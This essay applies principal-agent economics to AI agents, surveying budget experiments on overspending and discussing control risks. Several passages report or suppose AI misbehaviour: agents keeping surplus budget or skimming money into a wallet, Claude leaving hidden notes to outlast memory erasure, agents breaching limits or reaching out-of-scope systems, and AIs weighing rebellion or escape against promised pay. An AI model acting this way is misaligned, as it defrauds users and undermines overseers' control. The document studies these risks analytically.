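These duties don't yet apply directly to software, because only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can legally be an agent. Kolt uses them as a guide for designers and regulators. An AI agent might have to disclose conflicts of interest, for example, and a regulator might presume disloyalty unless the agent could explain how an action served the user. This would help only if the explanation were true, and Kolt acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to tell whether AI agents accurately report what they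 know.

Kolt doubts that paying a model for good results would work better. Money does not necessarily motivate a model, and training it to pursue money would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, which neither pay nor loyalty can fix.

### An agent that wants the surplus

The proposals differ in which self-serving gains they block.

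| Proposal | Overspending | Splitting | Delegation to sub-agents | Choosing what serves someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's bounded services | Removes the motive, if the task is truly limited | No specific rule | No specific rule | No |
| Ye and Tan's contracts | Yes, apart from overshoot in a single call | Yes, within one contract | Limits its total cost | No |
| Muruaga's ceilings and rules | Yes, for computing costs | Yes, for listed combinations within one session | Limits its depth, cost and potential harm | Only when it breaks another rule |
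| AP2 mandates | Yes, if the user sets an amount | Yes, if the user sets a total and somebody tracks it | Requires the named agent's key | Only by restricting sellers or goods |
| Agency law, as Kolt would adapt it | Forbids it beyond the agent's authority | Forbids it if the principal would object | Requires consent | Forbids it |

Ye and Tan worry mainly about loops and unpredictable costs, and Muruaga about attackers. Neither proposal considers an agent that wants to keep part of the surplus for itself. Suppose such an agent has a contract for 100,000 tokens and a job that needs 60,000. The contract ends as soon as the agent meets the success criteria, so the agent would spend the other 40,000 tokens on its own aims before delivering the answer. The monitoring program would record a successful job within budget.

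Muruaga's system would block the extra actions only if they broke one of its rules, and he explicitly excludes the problem of an agent choosing a worse action within its authority.

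## How language-model agents behave under a budget

Self-interest is only one reason an agent might waste a budget. In the supplier search, the fifth query cost $3 and was worth $2 to the user. A model might run that query because it overestimated what it would find, because its training rewarded good answers without counting their cost, or because it stood to gain something from the extra query.

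### Three causes of overspending

Suppose the agent takes another action whenever

V + g > w × c.

Here V is what the agent expects the action to be worth to the principal, c is the price, w is the weight the agent gives to the principal's money, and g is the agent's own gain. The principal wants an agent whose V is accurate, with w = 1 and g = 0.

| Cause | V | g | w | Comparison for the fifth query | Does the agent run it? |
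|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $0 | 1 | $2 against $3 | No |
| Poor forecasting | $4 | $0 | 1 | $4 against $3 | Yes |
| Indifference to cost | $2 | $0 | 0.5 | $2 against $1.50 | Yes |
| Gain to the agent | $2 | $1.50 | 1 | $3.50 against $3 | Yes |

The last three agents do the same thing, so an experimenter can't identify the cause from a log of the search and has to change one term at a time. If better information about costs and progress stops the overspending, the agent was forecasting badly. If the agent keeps spending when it can see the price and the empty budget, it gives the money too little weight. To detect a gain to the agent, the experimenter has to change only what the agent gets.

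Indifference (a low w) and gain (a positive g) are hard to distinguish in a trained model. If training rewarded long, thorough answers, either term could describe the result.

### Showing agents what they have left

Agents can also misuse a budget by leaving it unspent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. Software ended the run when the agent answered or used up either allowance. Some agents had a "Budget Tracker", a short note after every tool result listing the calls used and remaining. These agents also received advice at the start on how to search with a large or small budget.

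The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the tracker on three sets of difficult research questions.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 → 14.6 | 31.5 → 32.9 | 20.5 → 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 → 10.7 | 26.5 → 28.7 | 14.7 → 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 29.1 → 31.1 | 20.5 → 23.0 |

These are averages of three runs, and some of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. But accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, which would be unlikely if the tracker had no effect.

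The effect on cost depends on the comparison. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, with costs per question that include both tokens and tool calls:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches used | Pages visited | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
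| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues report that the tracker at a limit of 10 cost 31 percent less than the ordinary agent at a limit of 100. When both had a limit of 10, the tracker cost about 31 percent more. Each additional correct answer cost 64 cents with the tracker, compared with about $2 when the ordinary agent's limit was raised from 10 to 100.

Without the budget tracker, the agent used only 14 of its 100 searches on average. It often stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. With the tracker, its results kept improving as its budget grew. But the tracker's note also included an instruction to make the best use of its resources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing the balance from the effect of that instruction.

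The results suggest that agents plan better when they can see how much of their budget remains. They provide little evidence about whether agents are indifferent to cost, because nobody asked the agents to save money and the software enforced the limit. The agents also had nothing to gain from an extra search.

### Raising the price of a search

An agent with one budget for many questions has a harder problem, because it has to save its searches for the questions where they help most. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started by measuring how much a search helped on each question. In one task, models described 500 people, products and other subjects taken from real chat logs. Each model answered every question once with a search and once without, and another language model scored the answers for factual accuracy.

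GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave inadequate answers to 350 of the questions without searching. Searching improved 44 percent of those answers. On the other 150 questions, where the model already did well, searching made 32 percent of the answers worse. For example, the model correctly described the colour when asked about "Sky Blue", but its factual score fell from 1 to 0.58 after a search turned up football clubs with that name.

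The newer GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. Choosing the better of its two answers to each question would have raised the average to 0.94, with searches on only 39 percent of questions. When GPT-5.5 decided when to search, it searched on 32 percent of questions and still scored 0.85, so it often searched on the wrong questions. The 0.94 is somewhat inflated, because GPT-5.5's answers vary between attempts, and choosing the better of two would raise the score even if searching made no difference.

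Wu and colleagues then gave the models a total budget of $10,000 for the 500 questions and varied the price of a search. At $20 the budget covered a search for every question, at $50 it covered 200 searches, and at $2,000 only five. One version of the prompt included the number of searches remaining. The other included the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, so the model had to calculate how many remained. At $80 a search, for example, a model that has made 95 searches has 30 left.

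When the prompt stated the remaining number, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 hardly reduced their searching as the price rose. Gemma 3 27B and another Qwen3 model often went over budget even at prices above $50. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none controlled their spending.

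The two prompts describe the same budget, so the models did worse with the second because they failed to keep track of it. Poor tracking or forecasting can't explain the overspending under the first prompt, because the models could read that they had no searches left. They may have been indifferent to the budget, or they may have treated the balance as background information, since the prompt never told them to stop at zero and nothing happened when they went over. A firmer instruction might have worked better.

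The models were also poor at choosing which questions to search on. Wu and colleagues found that the questions they searched on only weakly matched the ones where searching helped most. A model that searches on nine out of ten questions uses up a budget of 100 searches by about question 111, and then can't search on any of the remaining 389, however much it would help.

Part of the problem is that models don't use the information they hold about which questions they can answer. Wu and colleagues trained a small program to read a model's internal state and predict whether the model could answer a question without help. They then let the program choose which questions to search on. With searches allowed on at most 40 percent of the questions, the average score rose from 0.67 to 0.71 for Gemma and from 0.64 to 0.67 for Llama, but did not change for GPT-OSS-120B. The method was much worse at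 predicting whether a search would help, because that also depends on what the search engine returns.

### Foreseeing failure

A budget also requires an agent to judge whether it can finish the job with what is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment on four tasks: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that require web searches, fixing bugs in real software, and running a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks.

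The researchers recorded each agent working without a budget, then replayed the recording to the same model one turn at a time. After each turn, the model had to give a range for how much more it would spend, or declare that it could no longer succeed within a set limit. If the agent went on to use another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 was right and 400 to 800 was too optimistic.

In the table, the first two columns of results are for the software bugs and the last two are for all four settings together.

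| Model | Tasks solved | Ranges that contained the true cost | Tokens saved by stopping failed runs early | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 4.9% |

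GPT-5.2 Instant solved fewer bugs than three of the other models but gave the most accurate ranges. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's success at tasks and its awareness of its budget. This figure is uncertain, partly because the paper measures awareness in one place by how often the ranges were right and in another by how well the model predicted success or failure. The paper also refers to 20 combinations of model and setting, but it reports no success rate for the warehouse, which leaves 15. With so few, a correlation of 0.35 could easily be due to chance, and the true link could also be stronger.

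The evidence of optimism is much clearer. In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that failed, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after they had used 60 percent of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Even these late warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that automatically stopping each run as soon as the model declared success impossible would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

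Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 tasks cost $1 each and 40 fail. If early stopping saves half the cost of the failed runs but loses three successes, it saves $20, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about $6.70. The forecasts also use tokens, which would reduce the saving.

This experiment tests only forecasting. The agent had no budget while it worked on the puzzles, and it couldn't act on the forecasts it made later. So the experiment can't show whether an agent that kept working on a hopeless puzzle was indifferent to cost, or whether the agent gained anything.

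Training can correct some of the poor forecasting. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on examples from the box puzzle, and its accuracy in predicting success or failure rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Estimating a range for the cost was harder. After further training with rewards for good estimates, 47 percent of the model's ranges contained the true cost, up from 10.5 percent. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score, so much of what they had learned was specific to the task.

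Another approach is to judge progress more often. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that models rate their own reasoning too highly. Its system has the model score how much the latest step added, instead of how good the whole attempt looks, and compares several lines of inquiry. As the budget shrinks, the system concentrates on the highest-scoring line. On questions that require combining several facts, it did better with a small budget than an ordinary method did with four times as much. The ordinary method runs several attempts side by side and can't abandon a bad one halfway.

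### Stated budgets and enforced budgets

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares budgets that the agent only reads about with budgets that software enforces. The researchers used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a public test in which agents solve problems by calling online services. Each task came with about 20 tools. The researchers gave each tool a random price between 5 and 50 and each task a budget of 50, which can be read as dollars. A run that went over budget counted as a failure, however good the answer.

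The table shows four of the conditions. In the third, a search method drops any course of action that would exceed the budget. In the fourth, called INTENT, a second model also forecasts what the rest of the agent's plan will cost.

| Model | Condition | Runs within budget | Average spending | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No information about costs | 34.5% | $102 | 19.1% |
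| GPT-4.1 mini | Costs stated in the prompt | 67.2% | $43 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Budget enforced | 100% | $35 | 44.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Budget enforced, with forecasts | 100% | $25 | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | No information about costs | 24.7% | $146 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Costs stated in the prompt | 87.6% | $38 | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | Budget enforced | 100% | $36 | 57.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | Budget enforced, with forecasts | 100% | $29 | 76.0% |

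Both models responded to cost to some extent. When they were given the prices, GPT-4.1 mini cut its average spending by more than half and GPT-5 nano by almost three quarters. They did this mainly by making fewer calls, although GPT-5 nano also chose cheaper tools. The tools it chose cost about $28 a call without price information, close to the average price, and about $20 with it.

But GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded the budget in about a third of its runs. It was given each tool's price and, after every call, the total spent so far, so it had enough information to work out that the next call would exceed the limit. Poor forecasting may explain why it ran short of budget before finishing the job, but not why it then made a call that exceeded the limit. Giving little weight to cost or failing to follow instructions could explain that call.

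Enforcement solved this problem but did little about poor planning. When the prompt stated the costs, GPT-4.1 mini solved about 46 percent of the tasks on which it stayed within budget, and GPT-5 nano solved about 55 percent. With simple enforcement, they solved 45 and 57 percent of all tasks. The gain is therefore about what we would expect if enforcement only prevented disqualification. The comparison is rough because the tasks a model finishes within budget may be easier than the rest.

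The forecasts made a further difference of about 19 percentage points for both models. Before each call, INTENT simulates the rest of the agent's plan and divides each tool's price by the chance that the tool will give the agent what it needs. A $15 tool with a 60 percent chance of working counts as $25, because the agent will probably retry after a failure. If the plan looks too expensive, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent which later steps are likely to cause trouble. INTENT used more tokens than the agent with no cost information, 1.7 times as many with GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many with GPT-5 nano.

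Making agents more aware of the budget didn't always help. Liu, Tian and colleagues also tested BATS, a larger system that Liu, Wang and colleagues built around their tracker. BATS solved more tasks than simple enforcement with GPT-4.1 mini but fewer with GPT-5 nano, while using more than five times as many tokens. Liu, Tian and colleagues developed a competing method, however, and they tested BATS on tasks unlike the web searches it was designed for.

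Both models in this experiment are small and date from 2025, so the size of the overspending may not carry over to the strongest current models. The task is also unusual because its prices are random. In a real market, a more expensive tool is often better, and an agent would have to decide whether it was worth the extra money.

### Giving the model a stake

None of these agents could keep what it saved or earn anything by spending. Testing whether a gain to the agent causes overspending requires giving the model something to gain. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) comes closest to such a test, although no model in the study receives any payment.

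Su tested agents on 60 office tasks, such as finding a common time in several calendars, under each of four conditions (240 runs). Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and half used a prompt that included the words "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". Agents with a fixed setup solved 54 of the 60 tasks with the neutral prompt and 52 with the bonus prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

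This is a weak test of whether models respond to incentives. The model already solved 54 tasks, so the bonus prompt could have added at most six. The bonus was imaginary, and the model could profit at the user's expense only by falsely claiming success, which a checking program would have caught. It made such a claim in at most one of 60 runs in each condition.

In the other two conditions, Su assigned the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget and gave every agent a second attempt if the first failed. All 60 tasks then succeeded under both prompts. With the neutral prompt, this cost 4.8 times as much. The gain came entirely from the scheduling tasks, where success rose from 60 to 100 percent. Su treats this allocation as part of an incentive system, but the agents in this experiment didn't earn the resources through good work. A stronger model with a second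 attempt would probably do better whether or not it responded to incentives.

Su proposes an "incentive elasticity" to measure how strongly an agent responds to its contract. It is the percentage change in the return on spending for each one percent change in a contract term. The return is the value of the completed tasks divided by their cost. In a simulation, raising the bonus by half increased the return by only 1.7 percent, and the resulting elasticity of 0.04 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cutting the agent's authority to a low level reduced the return by 75 percent.

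These numbers don't show how a language model would react, because the simulated agent chooses its effort with a formula that Su wrote, and the formula already includes the bonus. Removing checks on the agent's work raised the simulated return by 15 percent, but checks cost money, so the return could rise even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same. The large effect of authority has a similar explanation, since an agent can't complete a task it lacks permission for, however hard it tries.

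A better measure would track what the agent does, such as how many queries it runs after further queries stop being worth their cost. In the supplier search, an experimenter could let a model keep part of an $18 budget and see whether it ran fewer than four queries. If it did, the cause could be the money itself or an implied hint to be brief. The experimenter could test this by telling the model that the same saving goes to the user instead. A model that responds only to the hint would behave the same either way.

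Phelps and Ranson's shopping experiment tests which of the competing principals the model serves, not whether the model would take a profit for itself.

None of these experiments compares a fixed fee, a fixed budget and per-action discretion for the same model on the same job. The budget experiments change the limit, the price or the information, but the agent never keeps the unspent money. Su changes the resources and the wording about a bonus, but doesn't compare a fixed fee with a budget. There is good evidence that language-model agents forecast badly, and some evidence that they give too little weight to costs they can see. These experiments don't test whether agents would also overspend for their own gain.

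## Whether results about human agents hold for learned agents

Economists developed the theory of contracts for people, who want money and would mostly rather not work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* illustrates the theory with a gold mine whose owner can't see whether the miner is working hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three; otherwise, the mine yields $500. A miner on a fixed wage shirks, so the owner offers the lowest possible wage, $0, and expects to make $1,000. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find is enough to make the miner work hard, and it raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

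The paper argues that the same theory covers language-model agents, because they have information their supervisors lack and because models have covertly pursued their own goals in experiments. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are more doubtful. The bonus works because the miner wants $100 and dislikes digging, but developers can, at least in principle, design an AI agent's rewards so that it never shirks, which would make monitoring and bonuses unnecessary.

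Nobody knows yet what preferences current models have, or whether "preferences" is the right word. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Mazeika and colleagues in which models chose between options much as a textbook economic agent would. They also cite later work in which Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell question whether models have stable preferences. Unstable preferences would undermine applying several results about people to models. For example, a fixed total shared across ten machine repairs cancels a manager's bias only if the bias is the same for every machine.

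### The argument for a budget

A budget seems to avoid this difficulty, since it doesn't pay the agent anything. If a user gives an agent $18, the agent can take at most $18, whatever it wants. This reasoning depends on four premises:

- The agent wants something that the resources can buy.
- The limit counts every resource the agent can use.
- The limit holds.
- The agent will not do the job badly in order to gain elsewhere.

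If all four premises are true, the agent in the supplier search can take only the $6 left after the four useful queries. Each premise can fail on its own, and each failure causes a different harm.

### What a model would do with savings

Suppose training rewards a search agent for right answers and ignores the cost of its queries. A right answer is worth $40 to the user, and each $3 query halves the chance of a wrong one. The first query is then worth $20, the second $10, and the next four $5, $2.50, $1.25 and about $0.63. The user would want three queries, for a surplus of $26. Given a budget of $18, the agent runs six, because each one makes a right answer more likely, and the surplus falls to about $21.40.

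A learned agent that has no use for savings takes nothing for itself, but a fixed budget still limits how much it can waste. A fixed fee would give such an agent no reason to economise or to skimp, so the usual danger of skimping under a fixed fee would come only from the provider. To make the agent stop after, say, three queries, the developer has to subtract the cost of queries from the training reward.

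A model with lasting aims would have a reason to keep resources left over from one job, because it could use them later. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has suggested how training might produce such an aim by accident. Many jobs require an agent to obtain money, computing power or access. Training reinforces the actions that obtain them, and the reward is the same whether the model has learned to gather resources for the user or simply to gather them. Turner imagines an agent that reserves slightly more computing power than it needs "just in case", or skims a little of the user's online earnings into its own Bitcoin wallet.

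Only the decision involving the wallet would look wrong on its own. An agent that runs six queries to be thorough and one that stockpiles computing power would leave similar records, at least until the second used its stockpile. However, Turner's examples are invented, and his account is a hypothesis about future systems.

To pursue lasting aims, an agent also needs some way to carry resources from one job to the next. A program that stops running when the job ends and leaves nothing behind can't spend its savings. Memory and access to outside accounts would remove that obstacle. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, facing the erasure of its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

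### Resources the budget does not count

Employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentive pay. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with a model. Most jobs have several parts, and strongly rewarding the part the employer can measure draws effort away from the rest. For example, factory workers paid by the item make more items but take less care of the machines.

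A tight spending limit can have the same effect, because it restricts the one resource that the principal counts. Suppose the supplier database will answer a query for free if the agent hands over the user's purchasing plans. Each disclosure costs the user $4 by weakening their position in later negotiations, but this cost doesn't appear on the bill. The agent needs four answers and pays for them as long as it has money.

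| Budget | Paid queries | Disclosures | Bill | Harm from disclosures | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 4 | 0 | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| $9 | 3 | 1 | $9 | $4 | $13 |
| $6 | 2 | 2 | $6 | $8 | $14 |
| $3 | 1 | 3 | $3 | $12 | $15 |
| $0 | 0 | 4 | $0 | $16 | $16 |

A user who looked only at the bill would conclude that cutting the budget had worked. The agent will behave this way even without a selfish motive if it aims to finish the job and gives too little weight to the user's secrets.

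Access is another resource that budgets tend to miss. An agent may keep a password after the job that required it, run its work on someone else's computers, or make commitments in the principal's name. A subscription with a free first month and eleven more at $50 costs nothing today and $550 later, so it would pass a $5 spending check.

The principal can try to count more resources, as Muruaga does with separate ceilings on sensitive data and irreversible effects, but nobody can list every resource in advance. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning suggests another remedy: limit the easily counted resource less strictly. In the table, the user does best with the loosest budget because the agent then has no reason to disclose secrets to stay within budget. If each disclosure cost the user only $2, the tightest budget would be best, so the right choice depends on how much harm the uncounted resource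 can do.

### Limits that give way

In the theory of delegation, an agent can't choose a forbidden action, so a branch manager with an $800 cap never finds a way to spend $5,000. This simplification is reasonable for people, since an employee who evades a spending limit risks dismissal and prosecution. An AI agent faces neither, and keeping it within its limit depends mostly on other software, which may have flaws. In 2026, AI agents being tested reached systems outside their permitted scope.

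A small chance that a budget limit fails matters if the agent could then reach far more than its budget. Suppose an agent takes whatever it can, and its $18 limit fails once in a thousand jobs, exposing an account holding $100,000. On average the agent takes about $118 a job, about $100 of it from the rare failures. Cutting the budget from $18 to $9 would save the principal about $9 a job, while halving the chance of a failure would save about $50.

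Nor does an agent have to defeat any software if it can count on the principal to top up the budget.

### Doing the job badly to gain elsewhere

An agent that can divert money may take more than the slack. The table shows the supplier search again, with an $18 budget and queries at $3 each, for an agent that takes everything it doesn't spend on queries.

| Queries run | Agent takes | Value of the answer | User's gain |
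|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $6 | $28 | $10 |
| 3 | $9 | $24 | $6 |
| 2 | $12 | $18 | $0 |
| 1 | $15 | $10 | −$8 |
| 0 | $18 | $0 | −$18 |

The budget has then become a fixed fee, like the Alabama sheriffs' food money, and the user needs a way to check the work.

The limit stops the agent from taking more than $18 from the budget, but the user can still lose more than that. If the agent runs no queries and invents a supplier, the user may send that supplier a deposit. A language model can produce a convincing answer with very little work, so the user may not find out until much later whether the agent ran four queries or none.

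### Training objectives as incomplete contracts

An employment contract can't specify what the employee should do in every situation, so economists call it incomplete. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have argued that the objective given to an AI system in training is incomplete in the same way, and Hadfield and Koh take up the comparison. The designer rewards some results and leaves others out because nobody can write down everything that matters.

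Human contracts work despite being incomplete because law and custom fill the gaps. A purchasing officer told to find a cheap supplier knows not to bribe anyone or reveal the firm's plans, even if nobody says so. A court would treat those prohibitions as part of the job, and so would most colleagues. A learned agent gives no weight to terms that its designer left out of the training objective, unless it has learned them some other way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research on how to build AI that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around the contract.

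*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, models how much value is lost when resources are limited and an agent's objective leaves out something the user wants. A budget doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a user wants a report that is broad, accurate and discreet, and spending x dollars on any of these qualities adds 10√x dollars of value. With a $12 budget, the best plan spends $4 on each, and the report is worth $60. If the training objective includes only breadth and accuracy, the agent spends $6 on each of those and nothing on discretion, and the report is worth about $49.

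Doubling the budget increases the loss from $11 to $16, because the best plan would now be worth about $85 and the agent's report about $69. A smaller budget would reduce the loss, but also the value of the report. The loss would be even larger if the agent could trade away discretion that the user already had, as it did by disclosing the purchasing plans.

The comparison with contracts is also less exact for training because an employer pays a person who already has preferences and keeps them after work, whereas training is supposed to create the preferences. If training worked perfectly, the designer wouldn't need incentives, but it can change much more than the designer intended. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security flaws. When a user later described trouble with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin.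 A bonus for careless code might make a human programmer careless, but it probably wouldn't change the programmer's views on murder.

### Would AI systems earn large rents?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described two ways people could gradually lose control of the future to AI systems. In one, machine learning gets much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, and those goals increasingly diverge from what people care about. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well until they no longer have to.

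The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that these fears don't fit what economists know about agents. He expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If an agent produces twice as much, it may collect twice the rent, but the principal is still better off. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, difficulty replacing agents and coordination among them, but greater intelligence isn't one of these. Most models already assume that the agent reasons perfectly, and they usually predict modest rents.

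Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who has to choose advisers. He suspects the child would be better off with more capable advisers.

Christiano answered in the comments that the standard models assume the principal, like the agent, is perfectly rational. He argued that a principal who can't follow the agent's reasoning is much like one who lacks the agent's information, so a growing gap in ability should create the same problems as a growing gap in information. In his version of the example, the king next door gets much cleverer advisers, so the child has to rely more and more on similar advisers to compete, and loses influence even if the kingdom grows richer. Hanson replied that only some kinds of information cause trouble, mainly information about an agent's ability and effort. He added that the models that do pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent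 don't show huge extra rents.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who consulted both men and several economists, concluded that the two were partly arguing about different things. Christiano told them he expected ordinary rents on each job, not unusually large ones, and expected these to add up until AI systems had more influence over the future than people did. Economists can use agency theory to estimate how much an agent collects in rents, but the theory doesn't cover what the agent later does with them. For example, if a guard saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent.

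Carlier and Davidson also found the theory of little use for understanding sudden disasters. In nearly all the models, the principal knows every action the agent could take. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI system that a principal rewards for cutting carbon dioxide, unaware that one way of doing so would kill everyone. Garrett replied that the reward could encourage the system to choose that method, and that economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Hanson rejects this kind of objection because no literature can cover every combination of assumptions. His reply is fair as an answer to a general complaint, but a wide gap in ability is central to Christiano's case, and two papers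 provide little evidence about it.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked why agents should earn any rents, meaning pay above the least they would accept. If many agents can do the same job, they should underbid one another until the rents disappear. Carlier and Davidson accepted part of the point and changed their claim that AI agents "will" earn rents to "could". The question is pressing for AI because a provider can copy a model far more cheaply than anyone can train a new worker. Shahidi and Rusak, who study markets with AI agents, also expect firms to compete in supplying them.

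Competition doesn't remove every rent, however. In the earlier example, the user could check an answer only with a free test, which the good model passed 90 percent of the time and the worthless cheap model 70 percent. The user had to pay $5 a pass, so a provider running the $1 good model earned $4.50 on average and kept $3.50. If a rival offered to do the job for $4 a pass, it would keep $2.60 on average with the good model and $2.80 with the cheap one, so the user should expect the cheap one and turn the offer down. More bidders wouldn't reduce the $3.50, because at any price below $5 a pass, the cheap model is more profitable. Bidders could compete it away only by paying the user in advance for the job, which the assumption of limited liability rules out.

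That rent goes to the provider and is separate from anything the model diverts for its own purposes. Competition reduces such diversion only if buyers can see which models divert less. Copies of the same model also might not compete with one another if each copy treated a gain to the others as its own.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that economists study agents in places where courts and police work. In politics, agents have often destroyed their principals. Richard III was the protector of the twelve-year-old Edward V of England when he took the throne, and an administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya 36 days into his reign. These cases show that betrayal can be total when nobody can punish it, but not that the gap in ability between ruler and adviser caused it, since advisers have also overthrown plenty of adult rulers. A fair test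 would compare how often advisers overthrow child rulers with how often they overthrow adult ones.

Carlier and Davidson thought that contracts with AI systems would be enforceable as long as the systems were about as capable as people, and that people would stop using systems that broke their contracts. The second claim is doubtful if breaches are hard to see or rivals keep using the same systems. Shahidi and Rusak argue that AI agents can make contracts cheaper to enforce, although that benefits the principal only if the enforcing agents are reliable.

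For a budget, the disagreement is mostly about whether the limit holds. If the limit is enforced, a very capable agent can take no more money than a mediocre one, although it may be better at finding resources that nobody counted. If the limit can fail, the agent's ability to defeat it matters a great deal, and Hanson's reassurance from economic models doesn't cover that case.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

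*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers pay AI systems for their work and let them spend the money, after some vetting, on whatever they value. A system that has its own aims and gains nothing by cooperating has little reason not to try to escape human control, and payment would give it something to lose. The paper mainly argues that this is cheap if the system is risk-averse but prohibitively expensive otherwise.

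It recommends training systems towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how averse it is to risk. However large w gets, the utility never exceeds 1, so the whole universe is worth barely more to the system than a moderate sum. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the system with nothing. Its expected utility is about p. If the system believes that people will pay a promised sum x with probability q, cooperating has an expected utility of q(1 − e^(−αx)). The smallest sum that makes cooperation at least as good is therefore

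x = −(1/α) × ln(1 − p/q).

The table gives the result when a rebellion has an even chance of success. The last column is for a risk-neutral system, which values every extra dollar equally and needs a share p/q of everything it could seize.

| Believed chance of payment | Strongly risk-averse (α = 0.01) | Mildly risk-averse (α = 0.000001) | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $393 | $3.9 million | 98% of the universe |
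| 60% | $179 | $1.8 million | 83% |
| 75% | $110 | $1.1 million | 67% |
| 99% | $70 | $0.7 million | 51% |

At 51 percent, the paper rounds the smallest payment up to $394. This is a present value, equivalent to about 10 cents a day at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. The mildly risk-averse system would cost about $1,000 a day, which might be affordable if its work were valuable enough. The risk-neutral system would require half the universe, which a developer couldn't credibly promise and wouldn't want to. If a system estimates that payment is less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum is enough, even for the most risk-averse system in the table.

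If each copy of a model cares only about its own pay, the total cost also depends on the number of copies. A million copies cost $100,000 a day at 10 cents each and $1 billion a day at $1,000 each.

Payment could also get better work out of a system that would otherwise withhold effort. Suppose a safety task would lower the system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. The strongly risk-averse system would do it for $1.99, while a risk-neutral one would require almost 2 percent of the universe. In contract theory, these payments are rents, because the developer could run the system without paying it anything. The developer pays them deliberately to give the system a reason to behave when nobody is watching.

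Too much aversion to risk can lead a system to steal small amounts. In the paper's example, a system chooses between a 51 percent chance of the $394 payment and a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. With α = 0.01 it chooses the payment, but a more risk-averse system with α = 0.1 would steal the $10, because even $10 gives it most of the utility it could ever have. A wage that prevents a gamble on taking over the world may therefore not prevent small, safe thefts, so the system would still need a budget.

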